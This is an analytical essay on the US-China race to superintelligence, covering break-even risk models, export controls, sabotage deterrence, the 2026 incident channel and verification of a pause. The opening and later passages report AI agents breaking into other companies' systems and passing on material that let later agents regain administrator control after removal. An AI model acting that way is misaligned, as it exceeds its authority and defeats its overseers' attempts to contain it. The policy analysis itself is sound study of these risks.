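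The argument depends on failures that spread, and one part of the Hugging Face case resembles them. When OpenAI rebuilt its service in July, it erased the agents' messages, but models that had trained while the first message board existed soon created another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. The behaviour had survived the first attempt to remove it and passed from one model to another, even though OpenAI was by then investigating. METR did not study whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

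A lead in AI is worth less if accidents are a larger danger than misuse, because it protects a country much less against its own accidents. A country with better AI can guard against misuse by finding and repairing flaws in its software before its enemies exploit them, and OpenAI recommends using AI for defence in this way. But OpenAI was among the leaders in AI when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a longer lead would have helped only if the company had spent the extra time on containing its agents.

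## Proposals to win the race with China

Many people who want the United States to win the race to AGI accept that AGI could escape human control. They argue that a country with a long lead can deal with this danger better than one in a close contest, because it can slow down when it has to without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to reach superintelligence well ahead of China and use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world.

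The idea soon gained official support. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a crash programme to reach AGI. This was the first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report, according to MeriTalk. In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's claim that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither the administration nor Congress meant to regulate AI much.

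A country can want a strong AI industry without racing to AGI. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a government races if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. It then avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The case for doing this combines four claims:

- The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
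- China will race whatever the United States does.
- A lead gives the United States time to spend on safety.
- China is more likely than the United States to have a disastrous accident.

Each claim affects a different part of the break-even test. If the winner gains a decisive advantage, losing is worse, which raises enmity. If China will race regardless, American restraint does little to reduce the danger from China. Time spent on safety lowers the risk of an American disaster, and if China is accident-prone, an American victory is safer than a Chinese one.

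In "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps gives a separate reason to hurry, arguing that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Suppose that the uncertain years before AGI carry a 1% chance of war each year. Shortening them from ten to five would cut the total risk of war by nearly 5 percentage points. But haste can also make a disastrous accident more likely when AGI arrives, and in this example it does more harm than good if it raises that chance by more than it cuts the risk of war. AGI also might not make things clearer. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might each go to war expecting to win.

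### Would the first to arrive dominate?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If AI systems started to improve themselves very quickly, even a lead of a few months might be enough.

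China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so a decisive strategic advantage over it would have to overturn nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such an advantage a "strategic monopoly", and distinguishes it from one that lets a state subdue its enemies without disturbing deterrence. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide a monopoly by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotaging them with swarms of tiny drones, and building much better missile defences. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to get past.

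Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the claim for a different reason. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that some level gives its owner power over everyone at the level below. But the advantage might come only from a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A gap that wide is hard to open and maintain. The leader has to discover each advance, while followers can copy it, for instance by training their own models on answers from the leader's model. Spies can also steal the model. On a widely used five-level scale of computer security, AI companies reach about level 2 or 3, and only the top level would stop a determined attack by a major state. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which even an advanced AI cannot produce without factories.

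Even an enormous advantage may not let a state impose its will. In a forum post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to get the government it wanted. The technology gap between modern states and the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age tools, is far wider, yet all attempts to establish contact with the islanders have failed. These examples count more against remaking China than against disarming it, because making the United States safe from Chinese missiles would not require governing China.

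Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. They argue that this probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because if AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. But developers are most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also do the most damage then, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat its owner's too.

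This objection is strong but not decisive. In the first break-even example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 lifts the break-even risk from 22% to 46%. A sudden leap would then make racing a mistake only if it pushed the actual risk above 46%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't say whether it would.

They also question how good an American victory would be. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried project would give Congress and the courts little chance to prepare. The risk of an American dictatorship makes a Chinese victory relatively less bad. If this doubt lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5, the break-even risk would return to 22%.

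### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The congressional commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" in critical technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence "threadbare" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024). Mateusz reports that Lovely's main complaint was that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Technological parity does not show that China is trying to build a superintelligence.

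Most evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Mateusz found that in early 2025 AI was one of many priorities for the Communist Party, which seemed mainly interested in particular uses of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. States in an all-out race would probably have stopped such movement and sharing. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric, investment or the concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying to compete harder comes from technology companies, which gain from such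 a policy.

These sources overlap, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's co-authors and all of them rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept developing biological weapons. A superintelligence project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, though, because it needs a huge amount of electricity and many chips and skilled people. The evidence is therefore fairly good that China had no state-run crash programme in 2025. It is weaker evidence about private Chinese companies, or about what the government will do later. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

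Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once it "wakes up", after seeing AI automate programming, American companies earn vast sums and construction start on trillion-dollar data centres. This makes the Chinese effort largely a response to American progress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. Aschenbrenner could reply that private companies will make this progress with or without a government programme. But a declared national project to dominate China would still alarm its leaders more than rising profits would.

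An example by Katzke and Futerman shows how much China's response to American restraint matters. In this example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build the system, because that is the smaller risk. The same government would hold back if American restraint cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10%.

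Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states. They start with the scores a supporter of racing might give, then change them in two steps.

| Outcome | Supporter of racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

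The supporter's scores make this a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one after the risks of a joint race are raised. With the final scores, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice. But racing still never leaves a state worse off than holding back would, and it leaves the state better off if the rival races. On these scores alone, even a small suspicion that the rival will race would be enough reason to race.

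Katzke and Futerman strengthen the case for restraint by giving a lone victory a much lower value. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected score of 10q and racing has one of 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back when q is above one ninth, or about 11%. This threshold depends on the invented scores. If a lone victory were worth 8 instead of 2, q would have to be above one third.

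Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state that holds back removes one of its rival's reasons to race and can use threats or agreements to discourage racing. Judging by a 2025 RAND model, restraint without agreements is less promising, because incentives will keep favouring speed until states have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the danger.

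### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to "cash in" part of its lead at the critical time. It might delay for six months during a rapid series of improvements, or switch much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. It could do this with a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". He calls the hope of a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because either side could break the treaty and quickly get too far ahead to catch.

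The 2013 model of an AI race partly supports the case for a US lead. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes more care the further ahead it is. Getting the most advanced systems early could also help safety research, because methods tested on weak systems may not work on strong ones, and capable systems could do much of the research themselves. On this view, a year of safety work late in the race is worth more than a year now, so the United States should hurry to the point where the work becomes useful and then slow down.

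Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that hurrying shortens the time available at every stage. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Tests that reveal an unsafe system are also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. A country that raced first and paused later would make up some of the lost time, but only if it recognised the right moment to stop and still had its lead then.

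They add that technical work addresses only part of the danger. AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still help a small group seize power, or tempt a frightened rival to start a war. Dealing with such problems requires laws, treaties and public institutions, and faster computers cannot shorten the time it takes to establish them.

Pausing also sets a country back the most when a pause is most needed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe automated research that compresses ten years of AI development into one. At that speed, a country that paused for six months would give up what used to be five years of progress, while its rival might be speeding up in the same way. A government that had spent years telling its public that the country must win might find this hard to accept.

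Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would want to use a lead to work on safety. The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its builders intended. They also find it unclear how the plan would end. The United States would have to build the system without provoking China into a war, and then either frighten the Chinese government into accepting American rules or disarm and overthrow it without unbearable losses.

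No developer has yet given a clear example of using a lead for safety. OpenAI came closest to promising this when it said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that it never kept the commitment. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but this was after its agents had attacked other companies. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model while it has a clear lead, but has not yet had to keep that promise. The Manhattan Project also did not slow down once Germany was out of the race.

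These examples are few, and competing companies rarely have a long lead to give up. Still, the examples offer little support for a national strategy that depends on the winner slowing down. The strategy would be more believable if the government committed itself to slowing down in advance, for example by passing a law that required a pause when a system reached a stated level of ability.

### If the rival is more dangerous

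Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that China was more likely than the US to have an AI catastrophe. Aschenbrenner also worries that China might catch up by being less cautious. If they are right, the danger of accidents becomes a reason to race, because an American victory would keep the technology away from the more careless developer.

The break-even example shows how much difference this makes. As before, enmity is 0.5, racing raises the American chance of winning from 40% to 70%, and an American system carries a 5% risk of disaster if the United States is careful. Suppose a Chinese system carries a 40% risk whatever the United States does. Being careful then scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.56. Racing scores 0.7(1 − p) + 0.09, where p is the American risk when racing. Racing scores higher if p is below about 33%, compared with about 25% if the Chinese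 risk were only 5%.

In this example, even a government with no enmity towards China that cared only about avoiding a disaster would have reason to race if the American risk were below 20%, because racing would make a disaster less likely overall. Between 20% and 33%, racing makes a disaster more likely, but the United States still races because it dislikes the idea of China succeeding. At the 33% limit, the overall chance of disaster is 35%, compared with 26% if the United States is careful.

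The result depends on the Chinese risk staying the same. If the United States races, a Chinese developer under pressure to keep up would probably take fewer safety precautions, and might also speed up enough to cancel part of the American gain.

| American chance of winning if it races | Chinese risk if the US is careful | Chinese risk if the US races | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
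| 70% | 40% | 60% | 29% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 8% |

If racing raises the Chinese risk from 40% to 60%, the limit falls only a little, to 29%, because China wins less often when the United States races and a Chinese victory was already likely to end badly. The limit falls further if China would have been fairly safe without the pressure, and furthest if China responds by speeding up, since the United States then takes the extra risk for much less benefit.

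Little evidence supports the example's assumption that a Chinese system would be eight times as dangerous as a careful American one. The agent accidents of 2026 do not show which country is safer. Aschenbrenner himself allows that the Chinese government might decide AI threatens the Party and impose "stifling regulation", which would make China slower and perhaps more careful. The Trump administration, meanwhile, wants to remove rules that it thinks hold developers back.

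Chinese officials could make the same calculation about the United States. If each government believes the other's system carries a 40% risk, each has a reason to race, and racing makes both beliefs more accurate. To use the argument responsibly, a government would need evidence about its rival that did not come mainly from its own fears or from companies that profit from those fears.

China may not be the only careless rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these could compete with the largest companies. But if the cost of building AGI keeps falling, beating China would only postpone the danger from the least careful developer.

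### Widening the lead without going faster

A country can also get further ahead by slowing its rival. The main American tool for this is export controls on the advanced chips used to train and run AI. In the break-even test, controls can raise the chance of winning without adding to the risk of an accident. Suppose both sides are careful, each system carries a 5% risk of an accident, and enmity is 0.5. If controls raise the American chance of winning from 40% to 50%, the American score rises from 0.665 to about 0.71.

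Controls that work also weaken the case for going faster. If racing would still raise the American chance of winning to 70%, the break-even risk falls from 22% to about 16%, because the United States has less to gain by racing. Better security at American laboratories has a similar effect. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily get into them, and that without better security China would steal the key methods or the finished model. If the United States raced without fixing this, part of the benefit from the risks it took would go to China.

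Aschenbrenner did not expect controls to stop China. Its factories could already make chips with features of 7 nanometres, a generation or two behind the best, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip was two to three times worse value than Nvidia's. China could make up for weaker chips by running more of them, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make it possible to build a superintelligence on widely available hardware. Controls therefore give the leading country more time, and whether this makes anyone safer depends on how it uses that time.

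Export controls may also provoke China, which could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep it permanently weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as part of racing. In some formal models, a hostile competitor that is behind but has a fair chance of catching up takes more risks. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a struggle over chips adds to an existing danger of war.

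American policy has been inconsistent. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States is not fully committed to a race. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips needed to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise American advocates who want no restrictions on AI companies because they fear China will win, but who also want to sell chips to anyone who can pay.

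The size of the American lead is hard to establish. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner considered Chinese models at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected that within a few years America's better methods would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, provided that China did not steal them. Five months later the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", but it was referring to several technologies. President Trump says that the United States is "leading China, and all others". None of these statements gives the lead in months, and the two from 2024 are too old to describe the position in late 2026.

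Better measurements would not fully solve the problem. Rendall and colleagues describe current tests of AI ability as imprecise and say they often fail to measure what they are meant to, and a developer's best system may be unreleased. Theft could also suddenly erase a lead. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on whether the lead is two years or two months, and a government may be unable to tell which it has until it tries to slow down.

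### Sabotage by the side that is behind

Everything so far rests on the assumption that the losing side would let the winner finish, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage any rival project that comes close to a strategic monopoly. They reason that the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of its system or lost it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

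The sabotage could begin with spying, then move to insiders or hackers who quietly spoil a model's training. If this failed, the state could openly attack the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that supply them, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be especially exposed, because satellites could see it and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

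Katzke and Futerman argue that racing gains the United States little if China can steal American work and keep pace. If China can't steal the work, it has more reason to attack before the United States finishes. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be very difficult. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, in which the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. In one war game about such a race, the players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

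The break-even test can include both sabotage and war. In the example where the Chinese risk stays at 40%, the United States can accept a risk of up to 33%. If sabotage held the American chance of winning to 50%, that limit would fall to 18%. If racing also brought a 5% chance of a war as bad as an AI disaster, the limit would fall to about 12%.

The threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, however. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that governments might take the risk if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by then sabotage might no longer work.

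Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that destroying data centres would not stop people from discovering better methods, so each year a rival could do more with smaller, better hidden facilities. As projects became harder to hack, the threat would depend increasingly on missiles, and a government might fire them at the wrong building because of bad intelligence. They still think deterrence is worth studying as a way to gain time in an emergency.

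Two proposals from RAND researchers avoid both racing and threats of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first and however quickly it arrives. This would involve making AI systems and the AI industry more resilient, and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. With such defences, the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese victory, so enmity would fall and it would be worth taking less risk to prevent one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint, so it also needs China's cooperation.

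## US-China talks on AI accidents and verified restraint

The American and Chinese governments began to discuss AI accidents in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

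### What the two governments agreed

China accepted within a week. President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended a three-day summit in Washington on 25 September. The White House then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The dialogue was to meet again by November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI, so the name does not mean the talks cover only systems far more capable than people.

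China's foreign ministry described the same two steps on 26 September but kept the term AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

Neither leader promised to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China took the same position. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* quotes Trump as saying that the two had not spent much time on AI, and that most of the discussion was about the new name. He also ruled out sharing American advances, on the grounds that a country far ahead does not want to share.

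In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes that Bessent made no commitment to limit the technology's development. It also reports that Trump had recently told CBS he did not object to guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States second to China.

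Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military AI decisions. That principle is meant for weapons and would not have prevented any of the 2026 break-ins, which began in tests of AI models. The United States had announced a new chip export rule three days before the meeting, so the contest over chips continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

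### What an incident channel can do

A channel between the two countries can carry a warning of an accident, so that the other country has time to shut out an intruder or disconnect a damaged system. It can also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. When a runaway agent disables a hospital's computers, the damage looks much like an attack by a foreign intelligence service, and the hospital's government may retaliate before anyone establishes the cause.

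Such accidents can easily cross borders. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

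However, a government can only warn about what it knows. OpenAI took about nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials could have sincerely denied any involvement for more than a week. Anthropic's first breach went unnoticed for about three months.

Even a prompt message may not convince the other side that an incident was an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose could use the same channel to make the same claim. The other side would want evidence, such as the agents' records, but those may contain commercial or military secrets. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

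According to VietNamNet, the two governments have not said what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House did not give a starting date or say what information each side would pass on. Triolo argues that each country first needs rules obliging its own AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Without such rules, the channel would carry only what companies chose to disclose. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to judge it.

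The arrangement does not slow either country down. In terms of the break-even test, a channel can limit the damage after an accident, and so lower the chance that the accident leads to war, but it does not make an accident less likely or winning less valuable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult.

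The dialogue might affect the race indirectly, by changing what officials believe. A government that came to think disaster was more likely would have less reason to hurry. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

### When a moratorium serves both countries

If each country follows its own interest, the choice in Roussel and colleagues' model between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe has four possible outcomes:

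- Preemption: both race, because each fears falling behind more than it fears a catastrophe.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- Safe Harmony: both pause, because a catastrophe would cost so much that racing is not worth the risk.

Which outcome occurs depends partly on two values. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. Together they give the enmity of the break-even test:

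e = W/(1 + C)

If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is no worse than losing, W is 1, C is 0 and enmity is 1. If a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good, enmity falls to 0.2. The limits in the table follow from the model's formulas. "More uncertainty" means doubling the model's measure of how unpredictable the technology is.

| Contest | A joint pause is possible if enmity is below | A joint pause is the only stable outcome if enmity is below |
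|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, little uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Evenly matched, more uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Leader would win 80% of the time at equal effort, little uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Leader would win 80% of the time at equal effort, more uncertainty | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Uncertainty helps because a sprint is less tempting when it may achieve nothing. A clear lead removes the problem of trust, since at these levels of enmity the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. But the laggard has little to lose by racing, so it stops only at lower levels of enmity.

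Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time at equal effort, uncertainty is low, and enmity is 0.3. The leader then pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The overall risk of catastrophe is 5%. The leader accepts this because racing would be more dangerous.

The limits also depend on the 15% risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If that risk were 5%, the limit for a joint pause between evenly matched states with little uncertainty would fall from 0.39 to 0.25.

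In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain that year. These show that people are worried, but not that governments would give up an advantage. Roussel and colleagues themselves acknowledge that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

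Critics of a ban on superintelligence doubt that China would stop developing it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that shortly after a public call for a ban, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials would have to take that plan into account, though one company's plan does not show what the Chinese government would do under an agreement.

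The model treats each country as a single player, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing an election may put short-term gains above the country's long-term interest. The model also leaves out verification. A government that wants both countries to pause may still refuse to pause because it cannot tell whether the other country has stopped.

### What inspectors would have to see

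The AI Futures Project has a detailed proposal for a verified pause, called Plan A, which Gan (2026) summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited facilities and make their research transparent.

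In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a similar system, built around a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few, so inspectors can monitor training much more easily than use. The table lists what inspectors would need to establish, along with the advantages and obstacles Barnett identifies.

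| What inspectors must establish | What makes it easier | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Where existing chips are | Most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres | Smuggled chips without records, and military sites closed to inspectors |
| Where new chips go | A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones | Chip production spreading to more countries |
| What the chips are doing | Monitoring devices, or switching the chips off in front of inspectors | Tampering, or splitting one training run among many small sites |
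| Whether research has stopped | Few people can advance the most capable systems, and inspectors can interview them | Secret state programmes, or AI systems that do the research |

START, the series of American-Soviet treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, provides some precedent for verified restraint. Both countries accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no verification system. But chips, like germ laboratories, also have legitimate uses, so inspectors who find a data centre would need to know what it is running to tell whether it breaks an agreement.

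The computing limit would also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, then in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slowest of these rates and about 28 at the fastest. Over the five years of Plan A's pause, even the slowest rate would reduce the number to about 400, which a country could hide far more easily.

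Barnett therefore thinks that any pause longer than a few months would also have to restrict research. Limits on research may be the hardest part to verify. Verifying them would become much harder once AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviews with scientists would then reveal little. Plan A faces this problem because its pause begins only when AI matches the best human experts.

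Verification would also be harder if countries waited until dangerous systems existed. Barnett argues that a country might delete such a system and still be unable to prove it. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Because a copy might survive, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips that could run the model. This is a strong argument for an early agreement, although governments are least likely to accept the burden before they have seen the danger.

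### Why time runs against an agreement

Inspectors also have to find a breach soon enough for the other country to respond. Gan models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, for instance by adopting its methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

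In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep buying chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarts late in the pause has the same gap to close as one that restarts on the first day, but far more chips to close it with. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

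An example with invented values shows why this can end the agreement:

1. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both race.
2. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.
3. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend no more than that on inspections. In the example, this pays for inspections that take 18 months on average to find a breach.
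4. Such inspections need about 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of catching a cheat. From month 18.9 of the pause, the follower can catch up faster than that.

After month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than cooperation is worth. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If they cost twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If both countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

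The limit changes because computing power grows, so another remedy would be to stop adding chips. With a fixed stock, a follower that cheated late in the pause would need as long to catch up as one that cheated at the start. But freezing the stock would also restrict harmless uses of AI, and each country would have to be sure the other was not stockpiling chips elsewhere.

### Agreements between equals

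When two countries are level in AI development, each has less time to respond if the other cheats. A secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so if any lead is decisive, no amount of inspection can deter cheating. An agreement can hold only if the cheating country needs a longer lead to dominate its rival. With the values in Gan's example, that lead must be at least 6.9 months.

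| Secret progress a cheat needs for a decisive lead, at the speed of an open race | Last month in which an agreement between equals can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

The dispute over decisive strategic advantage therefore matters for treaties as well as for racing. Evenly matched states have time to detect cheating if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that only a wide gap lets one state dominate another, but they may not if a lead of a few months is enough, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader is also hard to restrain. It could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to begin at the inspection costs in the main example, though one could begin if inspections cost half as much.

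Chip export controls could give an agreement more time by slowing the follower. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, which suggests that better security at American laboratories could matter more than chip controls. Barnett favours export controls because they keep chips where inspectors can find them. Smuggling undermines this because smuggled chips leave no formal record.

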